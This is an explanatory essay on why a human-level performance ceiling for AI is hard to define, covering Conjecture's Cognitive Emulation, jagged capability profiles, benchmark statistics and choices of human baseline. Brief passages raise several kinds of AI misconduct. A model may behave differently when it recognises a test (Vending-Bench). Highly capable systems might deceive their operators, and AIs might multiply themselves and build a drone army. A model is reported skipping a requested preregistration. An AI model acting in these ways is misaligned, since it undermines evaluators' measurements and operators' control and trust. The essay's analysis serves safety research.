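# Uneven AI capabilities and the difficulty of setting a human-level ceiling

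## What is a human-level ceiling, and why would anyone want one?

A human-level ceiling is a rule that an artificial intelligence (AI) system's performance must not exceed that of a stated group of humans. Its supporters mostly worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, and think that nobody yet knows how to control such a system. A ceiling would let developers keep building useful systems without reaching that point. It is hard to set because current AI systems outdo nearly everyone at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy.

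### Limits on performance and limits on inputs

Limiting an AI system's performance requires measuring it, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems with each other or with people. A benchmark might contain three hundred mathematics problems and score a system by the share it solves. If researchers give the same problems to a sample of people, the people's score is the human baseline. A human-level ceiling requires the system to stay at or below such a baseline.

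An input limit caps what goes into making an AI system, whereas a human-level ceiling caps what the system can do. The input is usually computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations in training. Developers have to plan and pay for computing power in advance, so a regulator can check an input limit before the system exists, and the count requires no comparison with humans. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to ability. Better algorithms and data make a system more capable with the same amount of computation, so performance can gradually improve under a fixed cap.

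A performance limit applies directly to ability, which is what people fear. The drawback is that testers can score a system only after it has been trained, and only on the tests someone thought to run.

### The case for staying in the human range

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) is one attempt to get around that drawback. It is a short proposal from a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched in 2022 to work on AI safety. Conjecture wanted "predictably boundable systems", and put off the harder job of building an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as capable as people across a broad range of tasks) that reliably does what people want.

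The proposal uses "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone understanding how. Mainstream developers make systems more capable by adding Magic: they train a larger network on more data and then find out what it can do. Conjecture proposed to build systems from parts that the builders understand, track where some Magic remains, and make the whole system reproduce the steps of human thought. The emulation is "logical", meaning that the system should give the outputs human reasoning would give, with no unaccounted-for processes underneath. It does not aim to copy neurons. Conjecture's example is a system that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess."

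Conjecture's main argument for choosing the human range is that people have long experience running institutions staffed by humans and know roughly how humans go wrong. Laws implicitly rely on that knowledge. Laws against fraud, for instance, are designed for people who have to sleep, fear prison and can write only so many letters in a day. Existing rules would suit a machine that shared such constraints, but not one that escaped them. To check whether a builder has succeeded, Conjecture proposes replacing the humans in any scheme with emulations and seeing whether the scheme's behaviour breaks or changes drastically.

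Another reason to want a ceiling is to avoid surprises. Conjecture points out that users were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, long after its release. A developer who cannot list what a system can do cannot tell when it has gone from harmless to dangerous. Conjecture hoped that builders who understood their systems' parts could predict the systems' limits, then use these bounded systems to work on open problems in AI safety before anyone built something stronger.

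Conjecture argued that people know the human range well enough to bound the damage, not that humans are safe. It said that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm with an emulation. It also did not show that anyone could build one. It withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful systems, so readers can judge the proposal's aim better than its feasibility.

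### How good a human?

The proposal does not define its ceiling by a particular person, test or score. It uses the phrases "human-like regime" and, more loosely, "human(ish) capabilities regime". In June 2023, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Leahy gave a shorter version, describing systems "as smart as humans and no smarter". The host, Spencer Greenberg, said he did not understand what that meant, since Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was already superhuman at chess, and ChatGPT had read more than any person ever has. Leahy conceded the point and instead proposed a system that "solves problems the way humans solve them".

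The replacement rule, that a system should solve problems "the way humans solve them", limits its method, whereas "no smarter than humans" limits its performance. Leahy accepted that a system obeying the new rule would beat people in some respects, if only because it does not sleep. The evidence of compliance would be a record of reasoning instead of a score. He gave the example of a user who cannot program and asks GPT-4 for a program. GPT-4 will supply the code and, on request, an explanation, but nothing guarantees that the explanation has any connection to how it produced the code. A cognitive emulation would supply a trace of the facts and steps that led to the result, and the user could examine any step and ask what it was based on. Leahy thought this possible because human engineering already works this way. No single person understands a whole laptop, but an unbroken chain of people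 can each explain their part of it.

Greenberg objected that scientists often follow hunches they cannot explain. Leahy largely agreed and said that neural networks could supply the hunches as long as the steps between them stayed simple enough to communicate.

Leahy thinks that restricting a system to human steps of reasoning would also limit its performance, because the dangerous abilities would come from leaps that no human could follow or teach, and the restricted system could not make them. This argument has some force, but the restriction does not limit how many steps the system takes per second or how many copies of it run. Leahy himself said that a user who put such a system in a loop and told it to build nanotechnology would break the bound.

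Later in the interview, Leahy brought back a limit on results, but a very high one. If John von Neumann could not have invented a technology, a cognitive emulation should not be able to invent it either. Many people consider von Neumann, who did founding work in game theory and computing, the quickest mind of the twentieth century, so this limit is close to the best human on record and far above the ordinary adult whom "as smart as humans" brings to mind. It is also hard to test, since nobody has a list of what von Neumann could not have invented. And it is hard to square with an earlier part of the interview, in which Greenberg asked whether a thousand intelligences of von Neumann's level could make a billion dollars, multiply themselves and build a drone army, and Leahy found the sequence plausible. Leahy's answer is that an emulation is not an agent, because it has no will of its own and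 waits for a person to direct it. If so, much of the safety comes from that property and less from the ceiling.

Conjecture's later texts do not settle the question. In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023), Conjecture promises to avoid "uncapped scaling" and to build libraries of "human-level AI macros", small automated procedures for single tasks, with a person supervising. These systems would be weaker than superintelligence by design. Applying the limit task by task is a refinement, but the page still gives no way to measure "human-level".

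By the end of the next year the emphasis had moved. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) divides the company's plans into five phases and puts cognitive emulation last, after better infrastructure, a new programming language, and methods for extending systems first to more tasks and then to harder ones. Its theme is software that people can read, test and repair. It sets no limit on how hard the tasks may become, and the final phase states no ceiling on ability. The roadmap assumes that society will choose not to go straight for superintelligence, and refers to a separate policy plan for how. Its nearest thing to a reference human is an intern: cognitive software should do what one could put on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to do reasonably well. The intern describes what the software is for, whereas the remark about von Neumann described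 what it must never surpass, but the distance between the two figures still suggests how much the emphasis had changed.

Conjecture has not disowned the earlier proposal. It kept the July 2023 introduction online with a link to the roadmap beneath it, and on the product page for *Tactics*, its programming platform, it calls the product "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy stopped being chief executive in 2026 and is US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works against the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

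### Jagged abilities

Greenberg's example of Deep Blue fits an old pattern, in which the tasks that are hard for machines are not the same ones that are hard for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that engineers could fairly easily get computers to play board games or pass intelligence tests at an adult's level, but could barely give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

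The word "jagged" came later. In 2023 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, and his co-authors studied management consultants working with GPT-4. The model helped them with many tasks but misled them on one that looked no harder. The team called the uneven boundary between the two kinds of task the "jagged technological frontier". In *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick writes that AI does some work incredibly well and other work incredibly badly, in ways that do not match human intuitions about difficulty.

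In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence", applying the word to AI systems themselves rather than to the frontier. The Indian Express quotes his complaint that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which". The newspaper illustrates this with two examples. In the summer of 2025 AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

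Karpathy added that in people, by contrast, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. He made this remark on social media without data, and it exaggerates, since many adults are good with words and poor with numbers. Still, it explains why "human level" works tolerably well as a description of a person. A teacher who knows how well a ten-year-old reads can make a fair guess at the child's arithmetic, so one level can stand in for many. Describing an AI system requires a capability profile, which gives its results for each ability. A system is jagged when the peaks and valleys of its profile differ markedly from those of people.

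### Three choices

Turning "no more than human" into a rule requires choosing a reference population (the humans whose performance sets the bar), a list of abilities to count, and an aggregation rule (the formula that combines the scores into one verdict). The invented scores below, each out of 100, show how much the verdict depends on these choices.

| | Mathematics | Reading | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
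| AI system | 95 | 60 | 25 |
| Typical adult | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Best person | 98 | 96 | 97 |

Whether the same system complies with a human-level ceiling depends on how the ceiling is defined. If it must not exceed typical adults in any ability, it breaks the ceiling by 35 points in mathematics. If only averages are compared, it complies, because its average is (95 + 60 + 25) / 3 = 60, the same as the adults' average. It also complies if it must not exceed the best person in any ability. Finally, it complies if the limit is typical adults in every ability except mathematics, which might be excluded because calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades without anyone objecting.

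### Reaching a level and staying under it

People often treat "has it reached human level?" and "is it still within human level?" as one question asked from two sides. For a jagged system they are separate tests. Write $s_i$ for the system's score in ability $i$, $h_i$ for the human score, and $d_i = s_i - h_i$ for the gap. A system has reached human level in every ability if

$$\min_i d_i \ge 0,$$

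which depends on its weakest ability relative to people. The level that it reaches in every ability counted is its floor. The system stays under a strict ceiling if

$$\max_i d_i \le 0,$$

which depends on its strongest. Both conditions hold together only when every gap is exactly zero. The system in the table, with gaps of +35, 0 and −35, fails both: it has not reached human level, and it is already over the ceiling. A developer who says truthfully that a system is "not yet human-level" has therefore said nothing about whether it obeys a limit. An averaging rule hides the difference, because the average gap here is zero, and the system passes both tests at once.

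The floor matters to an employer who wants to hand over a whole job. One Useful Thing describes a team that used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are careful summaries of the studies on a medical question. The work took two days instead of roughly twelve work-years, and the system was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email the original researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases and the system could not fully replace a reviewer. It would still have exceeded a strict human-level ceiling that counted accuracy, and by a very wide margin if the ceiling also counted speed.

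For safety, a system's strongest abilities seem to matter more than its weaknesses, since it can do damage with one superhuman skill while remaining hopeless at others. But many harmful projects need several abilities together, so one weak ability might block the whole project. Mollick similarly argues that a system is only as functional as its worst components, but his essay also shows why a ceiling should not rely on such weaknesses. AI companies look for the weakness that holds a system back, and fixing it can suddenly improve the whole system. For example, chatbots could already condense a book into an outline for slides, but poor image generation kept the slides dull. Once Google improved the images, the same ability to summarise produced finished presentations in almost any style.

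## How uneven are AI systems compared with people?

A capability profile that compares a real AI system with people is hard to assemble because testers usually publish only the system's scores. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a good model to try it on because it is near the top of the general rankings and its published results cover a wide range of work.

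### One recent model, ability by ability

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, collected the scores below from Anthropic's documents and from outside testers.

| Ability | Test | Fable 5.2 | People on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzles | ARC-AGI-3, games with unexplained rules | 79% | Can solve every game |
| Using a desktop computer | OSWorld 2.1, with partial credit | 89 | No figure |
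| Using a desktop computer | OSWorld 2.1, strict marking | 55 | No figure |
| Finding known security flaws | CVE rediscovery | 90% | No figure |
| Clinical work | PhysicianBench | 64% | No figure |
| Legal work | Legal Agent Benchmark | 7.2% | No figure |

The human score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Fable's score there rises to 97.7% when different software connects the model to the game. The other rows have no human score, so the profile is hard to interpret. Each percentage also depends on how hard the test is, so a high security score and a low legal score don't show that Fable is good at security research and bad at law. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scores only 8.6% on the legal benchmark, and a human lawyer's score might also be low.

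In mathematics the natural comparison is with the best specialists. In late November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The newsletter is a second-hand source and does not say how Claude and Alpoge divided the work. If the proof stands, an AI system working with one mathematician has solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for over 160 years. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But *AI #196* says that AI systems "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

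In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asked Fable for original research in entrepreneurship, the subject he teaches. Fable chose the question, found public data and estimated that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, and it took less than an hour of his time. But the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable also did not preregister the study (publicly file its plan before seeing results), although Mollick had asked it to.

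Mollick found a similar weakness in a website that Fable built to recreate a famously hard literature course W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major factual errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was a children's game. Fable identified neither problem until he complained, then fixed each in minutes. He says he could not always tell whether the model's taste or his own instructions were at fault.

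Anthropic's tests in biology gave a similar result. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable with looser safeguards. Most participants in a 16-hour exercise said they could not have finished in that time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

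A low score does not always mean low ability. Andon Labs reported that Fable did poorly on Vending-Bench, the company's simulation of a year managing a vending-machine business. Fable paid 40% more for stock, placed small orders without bulk discounts and struggled with memory. It also treated customer complaints and supplier failures as traps set by the testers, which partly explains its caution. Anyone enforcing a ceiling would have to ask whether a system that scores below people can't do better or is behaving differently because it has recognised a test.

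### Reliability and the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models with people by estimating how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures that relates its success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the human time at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate. A model is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon, and 80% of the time on tasks at its 80% horizon.

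These two horizons can be far apart for the same model. A forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR's curve assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task's length doubles. If $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ the human time and $h_{50}$ the 50% horizon, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_2\frac{h_{50}}{t}.$$

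At 80% the left side is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The ratio of the horizons is 137/25 = 5.48, or 2.45 doublings, so $\beta$ is about 0.57. Extending the curve gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes for 95% success and about 30 seconds for 99%. The extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that an employer who needs 99% success can rely on the system only for much shorter tasks than the headline horizon implies.

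A ceiling stated in human hours would also have to specify a success rate. If a regulator limited systems to tasks that take an expert one hour, GPT-5 would exceed the limit when measured at a 50% success rate but comply at 80%. This problem arises less often with people, because an expert who can do a one-hour job usually finishes it.

The curve's shape is also disputed. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs roughly as METR assumed. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This finding also undermines the 4-minute figure above.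 If 2-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard for GPT-5, it would succeed at about 80% of both, and its 95% horizon would be under 2 minutes.

There are too few long tasks to measure stronger models precisely. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR (2026) later corrected the model it uses to estimate horizons, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

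Time horizons look shorter on everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A METR-style curve through the middle of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The comparison with Cotra's 12 hours is loose, because OpenAI's agents and Opus 4.6 are different systems and OpenAI only estimates its task lengths. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap is real and growing, because benchmark authors favour tasks with a clear right answer and real work is messier. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

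OpenAI's averages also combine very uneven results on jobs that one person might do in the same week. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

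### Putting a number on jaggedness

Comparing such results requires a common scale. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their unit is the z-score, the distance of a score from the human average counted in standard deviations of the human scores. For task $i$, with model score $x_i$, human mean $\mu_i$ and human standard deviation $\sigma_i$,

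$$z_i' = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right).$$

The outer part clips the result, so a score more than $C$ deviations above or below people counts as exactly $C$ or $-C$. Without clipping, one task at which people barely score could outweigh all the others. Morris and colleagues use $C = 3$ as an example, but they concede that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as 2.3 for the 99th or 3.1 for the 99.9th.

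The set of $z_i'$ values is the jaggedness profile. Its standard deviation is the jaggedness index:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i'-\bar z'\right)^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar z'$ is the mean. If a system is equally far from people at everything, $J$ is zero, whether it is far above them or far below. The index therefore measures the unevenness of a system and not its level. People are uneven too, since nobody is equally good at everything, but Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of many people, so a model that shares the human pattern counts as smooth.

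Their worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a school mathematics competition with 15 questions, on which the human mean is 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles, on which the mean is 64.2% and the deviation 22.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 and 41%, which gives

$$\frac{13.20-6.24}{3.5}=1.99, \qquad \frac{41-64.2}{22.8}=-1.02.$$

The mean z-score is 0.49. With only two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the z-scores, so $J$ is 1.50 here. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 and 75%, which correspond to z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47. Their mean is 1.38 and $J$ is 0.91. The newer model is stronger overall, and it is also less uneven because it improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

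The two human averages, however, come from different kinds of people. Students qualify for the AIME through an earlier contest, so its average comes from keen young mathematicians, whereas the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from people recruited online. The model's scores of 1.99 on the AIME and −1.02 on ARC-AGI-1 are therefore not on a single human scale. If ordinary adults averaged 1 on the AIME with a standard deviation of 1.5 (invented but plausible figures), Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would be 8.1 standard deviations above their average. Clipping would reduce it to 3, and $J$ would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 with no change in the model.

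### What full marks conceal

The clipping at 3 has no effect in this example, because even a perfect score on either test gives a z-score below 3. The maximum z-scores, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, are as follows.

| | Zero marks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, z-score | −1.78 | 1.99 | 2.29 | 2.50 |
| ARC-AGI-1, z-score | −2.82 | −1.02 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
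| Mean | −2.30 | 0.49 | 1.38 | 2.04 |
| $J$ | 0.52 | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

The highest possible scores are 2.50 and 1.57, which a system gets with full marks on both tests. Gemini 3 Pro is already close to full marks on the AIME, so only its puzzle score can rise much. As later models approach full marks on both tests, $J$ must approach 0.47, even if they become far better than people at mathematics and only slightly better at puzzles. The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 therefore partly reflects real progress on puzzles and partly the limit on AIME scores.

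A test's maximum score affects some ceilings more than others. If the ceiling is the average contestant, a score of 13.20 against 6.24 clearly exceeds it, and the maximum makes no difference. If the ceiling is the best person and some student gets all 15 questions right, no system can exceed it on this test.

Percentiles need similar care. Morris and colleagues convert 1.99 to roughly the top 3% of human experts by assuming that human scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). On ARC-AGI-1, the same assumption would put about 6% of people above 100%, which is impossible.

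The index also cannot yet summarise Fable's profile, because it needs a human mean and deviation for every task and the scores in the first table include neither. Morris and colleagues use their example to illustrate the method. They do not endorse the two tests, and they leave measuring real models to future research.

### Where the unevenness comes from

Training methods probably explain part of this unevenness. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good outcomes, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the method is harder to use when developers cannot define success clearly or must wait a long time to check it, as when choosing a research direction. In the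 same update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Morris and colleagues suggest, as a possibility and not a finding, that rewarding models for checkable answers makes them more jagged. Scores for two Anthropic models fit this account, though this is only a correlation. Fable, the larger and more expensive model, beats Opus 5.5 on many tests with objective answers, but Opus scores higher on two benchmarks in which a judge assesses the finished work.

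Another cause of this unevenness is memory. Mollick points out in One Useful Thing that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks the way an employee does, so they may struggle with jobs that people learn through practice, even while outperforming people at other work.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a more general explanation. He treats what a model knows as scattered points, between which it has to interpolate. In his model, uncertainty is zero at the points and greatest in the middle of each gap. If $x$ lies in a gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the variance of the error is

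$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-x_1)(x_2-x)}{x_2-x_1}.$$

He compares the points to the pylons of a bridge. If the gaps alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, their average is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short gaps and 80% on long ones, so the average gap underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users therefore meet an AI model's weak spots more often than a simple count of them would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons halves the gaps to 1 and 4 metres and the average gap underfoot to 3.4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer gaps. By this reasoning, more training improves performance without changing the relative unevenness. This result assumes that new points arrive in proportion to the old ones, whereas developers can aim their effort at the widest gaps.

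In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Ioannis Tsiokos (2026) experimented on networks small enough that he could check every answer. In each round, the network sees four weights placed in five slots and has to predict the category of the next arrangement. That category depends on the total in slot 1 and on a hidden setting left over from earlier rounds. Tsiokos trained the networks only to make this prediction. He then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that estimates a quantity from a network's internal state, to see whether they had learned to add up the slots.

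The probe could recover the slot-1 total 97–98% of the time and the other totals only 5–10% of the time. The networks had learned the basic skill where the prediction depended on it but had mostly not learned it elsewhere. Their predictions were also uneven. The average error was tiny, below 0.0003 bits, but on some test histories that Tsiokos constructed, the predicted probabilities were wrong by about 0.25. The correct forecasts for the two modes differ by exactly 0.25, so in the worst cases the network was about as wrong as if it had mistaken one mode for the other. Feeding the learned totals into the prediction cut the number of misread boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17, but some failures remained even with exact totals.

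This is the most direct evidence on causes because Tsiokos changed one factor at a time, but it comes from a single preprint on networks with a few dozen units. He says researchers still need to test whether larger systems behave the same way.

### Is the unevenness shrinking?

The fall in $J$ from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro suggests that AI capabilities are becoming less uneven, but it covers only two tests, and scores on one of them are close to the maximum. OpenAI's figures cover more varied work, but whether they show a narrowing depends on how the gap is measured. From March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The difference between the two rates went from 10 to 11 percentage points, which looks like no change. But the success rate on the longer tasks rose from 57% to 76% of the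 rate on the shorter ones, which looks like a clear narrowing.

Progress between model releases is also uneven. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, up from 42.5% for the best earlier Claude model on that test. On the legal benchmark, it scored 7.2%, only slightly above the earlier best of 6.4%. On PhysicianBench, it scored 64%, below the earlier best of 68%, a drop that Anthropic attributed to noise.

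The weaknesses of AI systems have changed in kind. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Mollick calling the best models "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that users often needed expertise to know where they worked. In his post on Fable 5.2, Mollick keeps the label but says the gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, and are harder to describe. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report a similar difficulty, describing these abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The remaining weaknesses are mostly in taste and judgement, where people have to grade the work and testers rarely have a human mean and standard deviation for comparison. An index like $J$ leaves out abilities that have no such baseline, so it could fall towards zero even if those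 weaknesses did not shrink.

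## Which humans set the bar?

Published comparisons of AI systems with people use different groups of people for different tests, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores for mathematics and puzzles. A regulator enforcing a human-level ceiling would have to choose one reference population, and that choice could change the limit substantially. Most of the candidates come from definitions of AGI, because researchers who define it have already faced the same choice. However, they were describing a level that systems might reach, and a definition that suits that purpose can work badly as a limit.

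### From the typical adult to everyone together

The lowest bar in serious use is the typical adult. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They leave out people with less schooling because many real tasks need knowledge that people usually gain through formal education. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, they would calculate the share of the sample that a system outperforms.

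*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match a "well-educated adult" across ten domains that the paper sets out. It counts abilities that well-educated people frequently have and expressly excludes the combined knowledge of all such people, which it calls superhuman. Its sample questions do not always fit that standard. The general knowledge questions cover the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a pose with the weight on one leg) in ancient sculpture. Many graduates could answer one of these but few could answer all three, so a list of things that educated people often know can easily become one that hardly any of them knows in full.

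*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system only with adults who have the skill in question, such as adults who are literate and fluent in English for a test of English writing. A system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A system that is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better is "Emerging", the level below these. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn it. Morris and colleagues decline to give a figure for "most", but they expect a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, since individual people are inconsistent too.

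Counting only skilled people raises the bar more for rarer skills. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of adults have a skill and that all of them are better at it than anyone who lacks it. The median skilled adult is then at percentile $100(1 - f/2)$ among all adults. This is the 55th percentile for a skill that 90% of adults have, such as reading, and the 99.5th for a skill that 1% have. A system that was "Competent" at everything would have a profile that no person has, close to an average adult at reading but better than 199 adults in 200 at both tax law and organic chemistry.

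Other researchers have found gaps in the scheme. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI against a checklist, gives the levels partial credit on one criterion because the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. It also notes that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels. The level names vary too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria for AI agents, lists the 99th-percentile level as "Exceptional".

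The most useful part of the scheme for setting a ceiling is its guess about where the dangers lie. Morris and colleagues associate the Expert level with job losses. They think concerns about extinction are most likely to arise at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels, where a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them. On that view, a ceiling meant to prevent extinction would go somewhere between the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. They offer no measurements to support this judgement.

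Forecasters need a bar to tell whether a prediction came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the 90th-percentile professional. An AGI must outperform that professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of each job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote on the same page gives a different bar, "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A profession with a million members has 100,000 people at or above the 90th percentile and only one top performer, so AI could reach the two bars years apart.

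The institute also fixes a date, comparing systems with professionals as they performed in 2025. Without a date, the bar would move whenever people improved, and they could improve by learning from the AI systems being compared with them. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, gives 2882 as the highest human chess rating on record. It says the figure is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them.

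Leahy's remark about von Neumann set the bar at the best person. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, combines many such people in its bar. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that the group defines a "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" as one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system would match the best chemist, the best lawyer and the best chess player at once. Bars like these are also hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring systems to match the highest score in their sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A sample's median stabilizes as more people are added, but its maximum rises whenever one of them beats the previous best.

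The highest bar counts a task as within human ability if at least one person, or at least two, can do it. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) used the two-person version of this rule to choose puzzles for a test of AI reasoning.

| Reference population | Who uses it | What a system must match |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education, faculty by faculty |
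| Well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Abilities that such adults frequently have |
| Skilled adults | Morris and colleagues | The 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of those with the skill |
| Professionals | Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Best person in each field | AI Futures | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
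| Many people pooled | Chollet and colleagues | Any puzzle that at least two people solved |

### One score, several verdicts

ARC-AGI-2 shows how far apart these bars can be on a single test. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 volunteers and averaged the results in several ways. Participants solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted, including grids from puzzles that the team later dropped. On the puzzles the team kept, they solved 66%, or 75% when the results were aggregated by puzzle. Yet every puzzle in the sets used to score AI systems was solved by at least two people.

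A model that scored 95% would beat the average participant by 20 to 33 points, depending on which average one uses, and fall 5 points short of the pooled panel. It would exceed a ceiling set at the average person but not one set at the panel. The best individual falls between the two, at least on the older ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report, records that two people scored 97% and 98% on that benchmark's private puzzles and together solved all of them. A model at 95% would score below both.

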